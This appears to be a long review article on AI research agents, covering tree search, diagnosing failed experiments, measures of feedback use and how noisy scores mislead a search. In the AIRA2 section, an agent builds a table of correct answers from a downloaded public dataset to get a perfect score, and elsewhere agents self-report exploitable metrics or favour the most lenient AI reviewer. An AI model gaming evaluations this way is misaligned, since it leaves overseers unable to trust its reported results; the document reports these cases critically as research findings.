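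The *FML-bench* scores suggest that greedy search wasn't AIDE-0's main weakness. All the agents tested had the same language model and number of steps. Autoresearch is also greedy, yet it scored 0.192, close to AIDE-85's 0.199 and well above AIDE-0's 0.150. Five of AIDE-0's runs ended early because its prompts had become too long for the model.

The advantage may also depend on the language model. The MLE-bench figures in the table come from runs with Gemini 3 Flash. With the stronger Claude Fable 5 and a larger budget, AIDE-85's score on MLE-bench lite was within one standard error of AIDE-0's.

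The self-improvement runs also rejected several other ways of broadening the search. One proposal increased exploration when progress stalled, as AdaptiveSearch does, and scored 0.040 below the best version at the time. Another let the agent decide whether to keep refining a solution or start again, and scored 0.078 below. Each score comes from one implementation on noisy tests, so neither rules out the general idea. But an agent that can change direction also needs a good rule for when to do so, and a poor rule can do worse than the policy it replaces.

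## How results change the next hypothesis

Most search policies rely on scores, but a score doesn't show why an experiment went badly. Someone still has to work that out, because the next step depends on whether the problem was the hypothesis, the code or the plan (training may have stopped too early to show anything).

The serial model leaves out the skill of diagnosing failures because it assumes a single pass through the skills. A researcher may still have to interpret the final result, but there is no later attempt for that interpretation to improve. The constant-probability loop model allows later attempts but keeps the chance of success the same regardless of what happened in earlier ones. That chance should rise if researchers learn from failures, and it may fall if they draw the wrong conclusions.

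### A bad idea or bad code

Suppose 40% of a researcher's ideas are good, the code works properly half the time, and an experiment scores well only when both go right. After a low score, the chance that the idea is good falls from 40% to 25%. It returns to 40% if the researcher then finds that the code was faulty, and drops to zero if the code worked. A policy that receives only the score can't distinguish these cases, even though the code is faulty in more than 60% of the low-scoring experiments in this example.

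Juneja and colleagues built an agent called ARTS (Agentic Reasoning for Tree Search) to make this distinction. It divides the work between two language models. The "scientist" chooses the parent node and the hypothesis, and the "executor" writes and runs the code. A run goes as follows:

1. In its first three turns, the scientist only reads the data, the starting code and the scoring program, and notes facts about the task.
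2. After that, it sees a short list of all past nodes with their hypotheses and scores. It can open any node to read the code, the training curves and the program's output.
3. It decides whether a poor result came from the idea or the implementation. If the implementation was at fault, the next experiment keeps the idea and tells the executor what to correct.
4. It lists five possible hypotheses with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random. When the scientist picks for itself, it tends to take the first on its list.
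5. The executor tests the chosen hypothesis, and the scientist adds a short lesson to a memory that it can consult later.

The executor has to implement the hypothesis as given. Without that rule, it substituted its own ideas, so the score was not evidence about the scientist's hypothesis.

One task was to grade eye disease from photographs. The first attempt retrained a large image model and scored exactly 0 out of 1. The scientist read the log and found that the training error had fallen while the validation score stayed at 0. It concluded that large training steps had wiped out what the model had learned before. An agent that saw only the score might instead have concluded that the model was wrong for the job. The next experiment kept the model, trained only its last layer at first and then used much smaller steps, and it scored 0.92.

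In a second example, classifying brain activity, ARTS had a promising model with an error of 0.557, but two attempts to improve it raised the error to 0.702 and 0.565. The logs showed that validation error was still falling when training stopped, so the scientist attributed the failures to short training and kept the approach, which eventually reached 0.467. AIRA, the Monte Carlo tree-search agent, started with a similar model at 0.513, moved to other methods whose errors reached 4.08 and 9.43, and never went back. Keeping the approach was clearly right, but the diagnosis is less certain because the next improvement came from blending pairs of training examples, not simply from training for longer.

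### The result on 22 tasks

Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with a linear agent, AIRA and the evolutionary system MLEvolve on 22 tasks from MLGym and MLE-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times, with eight hours per run. They normalised the scores so that 0 was the starting method's score and 1 was the best known human result. ARTS's average score was 15.3% higher than the strongest competitor's, and it had the best or joint-best result on 16 tasks. It typically trailed for the first hour or two before overtaking the others.

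The comparison doesn't isolate the value of diagnosis, because ARTS used OpenAI's o3 as its scientist while the other agents used the faster and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for both reasoning and coding. When Juneja and colleagues tried other models as the scientist on two hard tasks, only o3 reliably beat the starting method. They also removed parts of ARTS, including the initial reading phase, the sampling of hypotheses and the memory. Removing the reading phase and the sampling caused the two largest drops in performance, but they didn't test ARTS with a scientist that can't inspect past nodes.

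The agents' choices of which experiments to build on give more direct evidence. Juneja and colleagues looked at experiments that ran without a fatal error but scored worse than the experiments they built on, so a bad idea is the more likely explanation for the lower score. ARTS built on 1.4% of these experiments, compared with 64.2% for MLEvolve and 92.7% for AIRA. The logs didn't record errors in the same way for every agent, so these figures are rough, but the gap is very large.

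### The maze task

A correct diagnosis helps only if the agent acts on it. In MetaMaze, one of the 22 tasks, agents had to train a program to navigate mazes when only part of each maze was visible at a time. A network with memory, such as an LSTM, is the standard choice for this kind of problem.

In the run that Juneja and colleagues describe, AIRA tried an LSTM in its first draft and scored 48.04, its best result. It then built on other branches and never returned to refine that simple version. Five later attempts combined an LSTM with larger networks or extra rewards for exploring, and all became unstable and scored between 17.5 and 22.3.

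ARTS with o3 reached almost the same score, 48.57, without testing an LSTM. The scientist repeatedly identified memory as what was missing, but the random draw kept selecting one of its other suggestions that needed fewer resources.

The LSTM approach finally succeeded in a version of ARTS that used a much smaller scientist, Qwen3-4B, and trained it during the search. This version averaged 53.0, slightly above the best published score of 52.5. Without this training, the same model averaged about 30. One passage in the paper credits the LSTM solution to ordinary ARTS, but the results table and the description of the o3 run both contradict that.

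Training rewarded the scientist for each experiment it proposed. An experiment in the top 30% of scores so far earned 1, one that scored below the starting method earned −0.2, and one with no valid score earned −0.5. Results therefore changed later hypotheses through the model's weights as well as its notes. The reward also brings back the original problem, because a good idea with broken code earns the lowest reward. Training still raised the small model's average normalised score across the 12 MLGym tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, although each run needed three GPUs instead of one.

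### Three measures of the research loop

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents use feedback. They are a different team from the one that tested Qiushi Engine. Several of them work at Meituan, the Chinese company that develops LongCat-2.0, one of the seven language models in the study.

The seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times, for 756 runs in total. Seven tasks involved developing models, 15 speeding up software systems, and four writing CUDA code, which runs on Nvidia's graphics processors. The other ten were puzzles. Each task came with a working but weak starting program, an expert's solution and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A scoring program rated results from 0 to 1. All the models used Claude Code as their control program and saved a version of their work, called a checkpoint, in each round.

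The three measures come from the scores and logs, without a language model as judge.

*Solution framing* measures how quickly a run finds a good solution. It takes the best score so far at each of the first 20 checkpoints, averages these scores separately over checkpoints 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20, and then takes the mean of the three averages. An agent that scores 0.6 at the first checkpoint and never improves gets 0.6. An agent that stays at 0.2 for ten checkpoints and then reaches 0.6 gets 0.33. Despite its name, the measure depends on code as well as ideas, because a good idea doesn't raise it until the agent has a program that scores well.

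*Execution* measures whether each change works. A checkpoint scores 0 if the program fails to run or gives wrong answers. Otherwise it scores 1 if the agent had no failed builds on the way, 0.85 after one, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. The Execution score is the average over all checkpoints after the starting program.

*Feedback control* measures whether an agent keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks:

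feedback control = (retention + recovery) / 2

Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run, ignoring small differences. Recovery applies to each drop in score of more than 0.01. It is the share of the loss that the agent regained, divided by the number of checkpoints it took, with a discount if the agent tested many extra versions in between. If a run goes from 0.6 to 0.4, then 0.5, then back to 0.6, retention is 1, recovery is 1/2 and the combined score is 0.75.

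A run with no falls is scored on retention alone, so it can get a perfect 1 without recovering from anything. An agent can also recover by restoring its old code. The measure gives this the same credit as finding out what went wrong, so it covers diagnosis only indirectly.

### Similar results from different behaviour

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the lowest, 0.502. The gap between the highest and lowest models narrowed from 0.237 to 0.122 when only the best of each model's three runs counted. So weaker models could often find good solutions, but less reliably.

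GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished close together, but they worked in very different ways.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| First score as a share of the run's best | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| Share of the remaining possible gain achieved later | 46.9% | 16.5% |
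| Rounds with build errors | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Recovery after falls | 0.614 | 0.323 |
| Average number of scored rounds | 10.12 | 2.54 |

Gemini's higher feedback-control score is weak evidence that it uses feedback better than GPT-5.5. The last two rows show that Gemini averaged only two or three scored rounds, so it had few chances to lose ground, and that it recovered less well when it did. Li and colleagues attribute its high score mainly to retention and the small number of falls. GPT-5.5 started from weaker solutions but gained much more from later rounds, which may be the more useful ability for a long project.

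The weak points also varied by type of task. The CUDA tasks had the lowest averages for solution framing (0.370) and execution (0.850), but a high average for feedback control (0.924). The model development tasks, which are closest to ordinary machine learning research, had the highest average for execution (0.985) and the lowest for feedback control (0.743). In these tasks, the agents could nearly always get a training program to run, but had more trouble keeping their improvements. Some of the apparent setbacks may be noise, since two training runs of the same program can easily differ by more than 0.01.

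Feedback mostly led the agents to refine and combine known methods. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task. They classed 44% as combinations of several established techniques. After checking the candidates by hand, they judged only three solutions to be genuinely new approaches.

### Erasing an agent's experience

An agent may improve over a run because it is building on better code, rather than because it has gained experience. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. One agent carried on as normal, while the other started afresh with the same code but without the earlier conversation, the notes on disk or the comments in the program. The researchers compared the two agents' scores at the next checkpoint, because the fresh agent might rebuild the lost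 knowledge over a longer run.

Across 32 tasks, experience raised the next score for six of the seven models. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, 0.145 on a 0-to-1 scale. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest gain, 0.036, perhaps because it can find good solutions without much trial and error. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, mostly because a few of its experienced runs saved unfinished work that scored 0. Even so, experience helped Kimi on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

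This is close to a direct test of the memoryless loop model. Both agents use the same language model and start from the same code at the same point in the project, so the memoryless model predicts the same result for both. Their results differed on average, so knowing the project's current stage isn't enough to predict the next step. Part of the difference may come from the missing comments, which can make code harder to understand even for an agent that has learned nothing from past failures.

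Remembering earlier results helped the agents in several ways. GPT-5.5 had already found that one sorting method was slow, but the version without that memory tried it again. On a training task, LongCat kept settings it had found by testing many combinations, while the version without memory repeated the tests and chose worse settings. Both versions of Gemini had the same plan for speeding up a calculation, but only the one with memory still had the details that made the calculation fast.

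### How experience misleads

An agent can also remember a wrong conclusion. In one CUDA task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and stuck with a weaker method. The agent without that memory tried the strong algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the agent that had given up on it. GLM-5.2 made a milder mistake on another task. With memory, it kept refining its current approach, while the agent without memory moved to a bolder version of the same idea and did better.

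Noisy results cause a similar problem. DeepSeek had to choose training examples that would make a small language model better at following instructions. On a 50-question test, the model scored 0.52 after training on one selection, up from 0.48 originally. The standard error was about 0.07, so the difference was weak evidence of improvement. By its own account, DeepSeek spent six rounds trying to match or beat 0.52. It then switched to all 541 questions and found that every substantial round of training had made the model worse.

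Li and colleagues also tested whether lessons from one task help with another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from a completed task, then used it on other tasks of the same kind, 19 in all. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.093. Its lessons focused on checking results and undoing bad changes, and its runs that scored 0 fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Gemini's average fell by 0.017. Claude Opus 4.7's average hardly changed, but on one task it spent six rounds applying a trick that saves time when inputs repeat, even though nearly all the inputs were different.

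How an agent records its experience also affects its results, and a longer record isn't necessarily better. For the three models tested with both, written lessons raised the average score by 0.035, while access to all the files from the earlier task lowered it by 0.007. Lessons that help one model may not help another. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 from its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's.

### Constraints that build up in Arbor

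*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, an agent built around its written lessons. Arbor keeps a hypothesis tree. Unlike in an ordinary search tree, the upper nodes are broad research directions and only the lowest nodes are experiments. Each node stores a hypothesis, a lesson (which the developers call an "insight") and a record of the code and results.

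A long-running coordinator manages the tree and sends each experiment to a temporary executor. The executor can fix its code as often as necessary, but it can't change the hypothesis, for the same reason as in ARTS. When the result comes back, the coordinator writes a lesson at that experiment's node and then revises the lessons of the nodes above it. One failed experiment can therefore constrain a whole direction, and eventually the whole project.

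Jin and colleagues describe one run in detail. The task was to improve a program that answers hard questions by searching the web, using questions from a benchmark called BrowseComp. The agent's understanding changed in stages:

1. It began with the idea that the program was accepting answers that fitted the obvious clues but missed the finer details. Stricter checking did raise accuracy on the development questions.
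2. Further tests showed that a checker could reject wrong answers but rarely find a right one that the search had missed. Part of the gain had also come from tidier formatting of answers. The coordinator turned to finding more evidence.
3. It ran several independent searches and compared the evidence behind each candidate answer. This could rescue a correct answer that only a minority of searches had found.
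4. It then ruled out three extensions. Giving the searchers different personas only reordered the same findings, and letting the judge do its own searches overfitted the development questions. When all the searchers divided up the question in the same way, their searches became less independent.

In the final design, the searchers shared evidence but not plans. That design came partly from earlier failures, which had shown what the program lacked and which fixes wouldn't work. A serial model would have ended the project with the first checker and counted it as a success.

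Arbor raised accuracy on 300 held-out questions from 45.3% to 67.7%. With the same time limit, Claude Code reached 53.3% and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached 50.0%. Arbor had used those questions to decide which changes to adopt, so its score is somewhat inflated. But it ran only 26 experiments, and picking the luckiest of 26 equally good programs would add about 6 points, far less than the 22 it gained.

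To test whether the lessons mattered, Jin and colleagues ran three versions of Arbor on the 22 competitions in MLE-bench lite. The full system won medals in 18 competitions (81.8%), the version without the tree in 14 (63.6%), and the version with the tree but no lessons passed upwards in 12 (54.5%). All three always produced a valid submission, so the difference came from the quality of the solutions. The results suggest that a tree is of little use without the lessons, but a gap of two competitions is too small to rank the two weaker versions.

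Arbor has more trouble when small refinements stop working. In a language model design task, it identified that adjusting one setting at a time would bring little further improvement and that a larger change was needed, but nothing in the tree indicated what that change should be.

### Agents that revise their own method

Results can also change how an agent searches. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary agent that can rewrite its own rules for choosing parents, keeping old solutions, diagnosing failures and instructing the models that write code. It can't change the official scoring program or its budget of 100 candidate programs. After each batch, the agent examines the results and decides whether to revise its method.

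Organon revised itself on all 21 tasks in the study, between 2 and 22 times per run. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. Seven of the first eight failures had the same cause, a formatting rule about where the program loads a software library. Once the agent knew this, it produced a program almost 16 times as fast as the standard one.

In a programming contest about moving boxes, the agent found that large redesigns had worked only when they started from short programs. Its rule for keeping the highest-scoring programs had discarded the short ones, so the agent changed the rule to also keep the best short program.

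The agent's revisions could also be wrong. In another contest, a faulty rule kept the five weakest programs instead of the strongest. The agent discovered the mistake by checking which programs had survived. After the correction, it recovered a discarded program from which the eventual winner descended. On 12 of the 21 tasks, the agent withdrew at least one earlier revision.

On ten programming contests, Organon's average score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, the best of three other evolutionary systems using the same main language model and number of candidates. Organon led on three of four tasks that involved speeding up calculations, but trailed on two of three mathematical tasks.

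These comparisons don't show how much the revisions contributed. Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But half of the runs made their first revision within about four attempts, with roughly 96 of the 100 still to come, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled tests of individual revisions for future work.

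An experiment in *Beyond Final Scores* suggests that such revisions may not transfer far. Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the control program for LongCat on three software-speed tasks. The new program instructed the agent to find out what the scorer rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, but did not clearly improve on different kinds of task.

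### A loop model that learns

The loop model can include learning if it counts informative failures, meaning failures that the researcher diagnoses correctly. Take the earlier example, in which each attempt succeeds 16% of the time. Suppose each informative failure adds 4 percentage points, up to a limit of 40%. After j informative failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability

q(j) = 0.16 + 0.04 × j, or 0.40 if that is smaller

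Let d be the chance that a failure is informative. If d = 0, the chance of success stays constant. If d = 1, it is 16% on the first attempt, 20% on the second, 24% on the third, and so on.

The last column of the table adds misleading failures. There, 90% of failures are informative, but the other 10% lead the researcher to rule out the only approach that works, so the project never succeeds. The figures show the chance of success within a given number of attempts.

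| Attempts | Constant odds (d = 0) | Half informative (d = 0.5) | All informative (d = 1) | 90% informative, 10% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 44.9% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 75.0% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 94.0% | 97.9% | 74.4% |

The first row is the same in every column, so a test that allows only one attempt can't detect any difference in diagnosis. Over a whole project, the average number of attempts falls from 6.25 with constant odds to 4.65 when half the failures are informative, and to 4.04 when all of them are. Perfect coding without any learning would reduce it only to 5, so in this example a researcher gains more from correctly diagnosing half of all failures than from writing code that always works.

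Misleading failures matter more as the number of attempts grows. With five attempts, the researcher in the last column is still ahead of one who learns nothing. With ten, that researcher is behind, and their chance of success will never exceed about 75%, however many more attempts they make. The researcher who learns nothing reaches 97% after twenty attempts because they never rule out the right approach. DeepSeek's abandoned algorithm is a real example of a misleading failure, and it suggests that an agent should sometimes retest an idea it has rejected, especially after a single failure.

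A model with constant odds still makes wrong predictions when it is fitted to the average number of attempts. If every failure is informative, projects take 4.04 attempts on average, which a constant model matches with a success rate of about 25% per attempt. That model overestimates the share of projects that succeed within three attempts, predicting 57% when the true figure is 49%, and underestimates the share that succeed within ten, predicting 94% instead of 98%.

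Estimating d from records of real projects is difficult because easy projects finish early, and those that reach a tenth attempt tend to be hard. So the success rate can fall from one attempt to the next even while every researcher is learning. The experiment that erased the agents' experience avoids this problem by starting both versions from the same code. But it measured gains in score, not in the chance of finishing a project, so its results can't be used to estimate d or the 4 points that each informative failure adds here.

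## When the score that guides the search is wrong

Learning from results helps only if the results are reliable. Measuring a single idea badly makes one result wrong, but in a search the same error also affects which experiment to build on and which version to keep. DeepSeek, for example, spent six rounds trying to match a score of 0.52 that was probably luck.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

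Suppose a search produces 100 candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement adds an independent random error with the same spread. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so the winner's true quality is on average only half its score, or about 1.77.

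More generally, let q² be the variance of true quality and e² the variance of the error. With m(n) again standing for the expected largest of n standard draws,

expected winning score = √(q² + e²) × m(n)

expected true quality of the winner = expected winning score × q² / (q² + e²)

Measuring each candidate r times and averaging the results divides e² by r. A researcher who can afford 100 measurements could therefore test fewer candidates more carefully:

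| Candidates | Measurements of each | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 |

With 25 candidates, the winner is almost as good as with 100, and its score exceeds its true quality by 0.44 instead of 1.77. Testing 50 gives a slightly better winner than either. These figures count only the effort of measuring candidates, so testing fewer looks even better if candidates also take time to write.

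The researcher could also test all 100 once and then measure the winner again. The new score would average 1.77, because its error didn't affect which one was selected. One extra measurement removes the bias from the reported score, although any single measurement could still be far from the true value.

Statisticians call this selection effect the optimizer's curse. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, shows that measuring again doesn't always help. Repeated evaluations of the same wing agreed in 800 of 809 cases, so an agent can trust the score of a wing that the evaluator has already tested. The danger is in the lower-compute estimates that a search uses to screen untested designs. If an estimate overrates a certain shape, repeating it gives the same wrong answer.

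The example also assumes that each candidate's error is independent. This exaggerates the problem when all candidates face the same test, because an unusually easy set of questions raises every score and leaves the ranking much the same. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning tools on 58 datasets, choosing the best of 80 candidates by test score inflated the winner's score by 0.27 accuracy points on average. A formula that ignores shared error gives an upper bound of 1.30, though part of the difference arises because the two figures use different baselines.

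### Accepting changes that do harm

Noise can do more damage when a search builds each version on the last. A change that makes a program worse by one standard error of the test still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. If a greedy search tries four such changes per round, with independent errors, at least one will look like an improvement in about half of the rounds. The search keeps these changes, so the program gets steadily worse while the log shows only gains.

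In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions the loop never used. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

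When the loop used 16 questions to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the questions it had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The same inflation can affect measures such as the feedback control score, which compares a run's final score with its highest.

These loops didn't decline as steadily as the four-change example suggests, probably because they reused the same questions in every round. When a version scored high by luck, the loop judged later versions against that score. This protects the loop from some harmful changes, but it may also block real improvements. Hu and Tang couldn't establish how many improvements it blocked.

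None of the stricter rules tried beat the greedy rule over whole runs, including one that chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### The validation-test gap in AIRA2

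The same problem affects agents that do machine learning research. Toledo and colleagues' agents chose their final solutions by validation score. Choosing by test score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some agents also got worse in long runs, which looked like overfitting.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the trouble came from how the agents measured their work. The agents wrote their own evaluation code and reported their own scores, so they could exploit the metric or miscalculate it. Different solutions could also use different splits of the data, so a weak one could win on a lucky split. Sometimes the control program misread a score or missed it. The same validation data was also used both to guide the search and to choose the winner.

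In a competition to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie, an agent stored the correct answers as words but set up the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly 0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. That one wrong score would have made a greedy search build on this solution from then on, because no correctly scored solution could beat it.

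AIRA2, the new agent, changes the evaluation in four ways:

1. It splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. Every candidate uses the same split.
2. It hides the answers in both 10% portions from the agents that write the code.
3. A separate program scores every solution, so agents no longer report their own results.
4. The search never uses the data reserved for the final choice.

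Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions, and then removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the average percentile rank, where 100 means first place on the competition's leaderboard. All these versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the new evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
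| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| No evolution (every solution starts from scratch) | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Operators that can't run and debug code as they work | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Removing the new evaluation hurt performance at 72 hours more than any other change. Without it, the agent didn't improve over the last two days. The new evaluation's benefit is 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

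The team made four changes to the evaluation together and isolated the effect of only one. Choosing the final solution with the search data worked almost as well as using the reserved data, and test results kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the validation data. This fits the selection effect, because solutions that share a split also share much of their error. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the fixed split from that of hiding the answers or taking the scoring away from the agents.

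A fixed evaluation can still mislead a search. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check each method against the results of six models. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error for a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models to check against, the agent could fit their peculiarities.

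### Iteration in a trading benchmark

Financial data can be used to test whether improvements last into a later period. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models to write programs that choose Chinese shares. In the iterative version, a model could test up to five strategies on 2022 and 2023 data and revise its code after each test. It then submitted one strategy, which the benchmark ran on 2024 data. In the one-shot version, the model received no feedback on performance.

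Qian and colleagues compared each model's best iterative run with its best one-shot run. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine returns with measures such as risk. Iteration raised the average score by 10.4 points on the research period, but by only 5.7 on the sealed year.

| Model | Gain on 2022–2023 | Gain on 2024 | Change in 2024 return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | +17.2 | +19.7 | +16.2 |
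| GPT-6 Astra | +15.7 | +16.2 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +18.0 | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13.1 | −4.6 | −13.6 |
| Average of all nine | +10.4 | +5.7 | +2.9 |

Some of what the models learned also helped after the research period. GPT-6 Astra's early strategies lost money in both research years. It then added a rule to hold cash unless share prices had recently been rising, which kept it out of a steep fall in early 2024. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved almost as much over the research period but did worse in 2024 than its one-shot version. Only four of the nine models earned higher returns in 2024 with iteration.

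The comparison itself has a selection problem, because Qian and colleagues picked each model's best runs by a total score that gives 70% of its weight to 2024, the sealed year. Their full results allow a fairer comparison, with each model at its highest reasoning setting in both versions. The gap remains, with average gains of 14.5 points on the research period and 9.1 on the sealed year.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from overfitting. The 2024 score combines its measures by an unpublished rule, so a point may not mean the same in both periods. Markets also change from year to year. Picking the luckiest strategy can't explain the whole gap, since only three of the nine models submitted the strategy with the highest return in the research period. A model may also have fitted its code to those two years while revising it. In any case, a forecaster who assumed the research-period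 gains would carry over would have expected nearly twice the improvement that appeared in 2024.

### Should one score both guide and judge?

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents should use one signal to guide the search and a different one to decide whether it has found anything. The paper bases this on fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Crashes are too rare to guide the search, so the testing software also tracks coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input reaches, and makes further changes to inputs that reach new code. But reaching new code doesn't prove there is a bug, so the software checks for crashes and other errors separately.

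He and colleagues suggest that the equivalent of coverage in research would measure whether an experiment has ruled out an explanation or sharpened a prediction. The final check would use evidence that the search could not optimise against, such as hidden data or an independent replication. They predict that this check will reduce the number of false discoveries among the reported results, but they don't claim that it will make the search better at finding things.

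The evidence so far fits that modest prediction. The seventh model in *cua-speedrun* showed that an apparent improvement wasn't real, and Hu and Tang's fresh questions corrected the average reported gain. But their rule for confirming each change on separate questions didn't produce better final instructions, and AIRA2's reserved data hardly improved its choice of solution. Improving the signal that guides the search seems more useful for getting a better result, rather than just a more accurate report.

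Not every project needs two signals. The evaluator in *WingBench* almost always gives the same score when it tests a wing twice, so that score can serve both purposes, provided it measures what the user wants.

Separate data are not always enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a theoretical example in which a predictive model is accurate on past data but has the wrong form. The treatment chosen using the model has about the same predicted benefit as the best one available, but its true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't reveal the mistake, because the chosen treatment lies where the model is wrong. A researcher would have to try the treatment to discover that it doesn't work.

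Hidden answers must also be hard to find elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked the code by hand and had concerns about the integrity of five of those results. On one task, answering questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset and built a table of the correct answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78, and would have passed for a breakthrough if the only check had been an automatic comparison with the hidden answers.

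He and colleagues also give an example of better guidance, in which an agent had to discover the laws of a simulated world containing three hidden kinds of particle. In one run, it saw two extra readings after each experiment, which showed how badly its current law fitted the data relative to the noise and which conditions it had already explored. The poor fit led it to suspect that the particles had different charges, and it identified all three kinds. Without the readings, the same agent submitted a law of the wrong form. He and colleagues present this pair of runs only as proof that the approach can work. Both runs faced the same hidden final check, so the comparison does not test the benefit of separating guidance from judgement.

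### Research without a single score

Many research questions have no score that a program can calculate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and additional credit for GPUs.

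The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU environments, running hundreds of experiments and assembling complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

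A separate AI reviewer read the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered decisive, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also introduced another form of the selection effect by giving too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

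The agents could have started again. The one working on the second question tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often relying on small tests with artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such method would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They had feedback that the work was failing, but they used it to edit their papers instead of choosing a new direction.

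The AI reviewer may not have been a reliable guide anyway. It usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different control program and found many of the same failures, although this agent used a real dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days. They have not yet tested newer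 models.

Agents with an automatic score can repeat the search loop far more often. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, examined 139 public software projects related to AI research agents and found that 85 compare candidates by a single number. They propose that fast iteration goes with narrowly defined outputs that a program can score, while open-ended outputs need slower and more expensive judgement. To test this, they searched 25 newly collected projects for one that produced open-ended work in under ten minutes per round, and found none.

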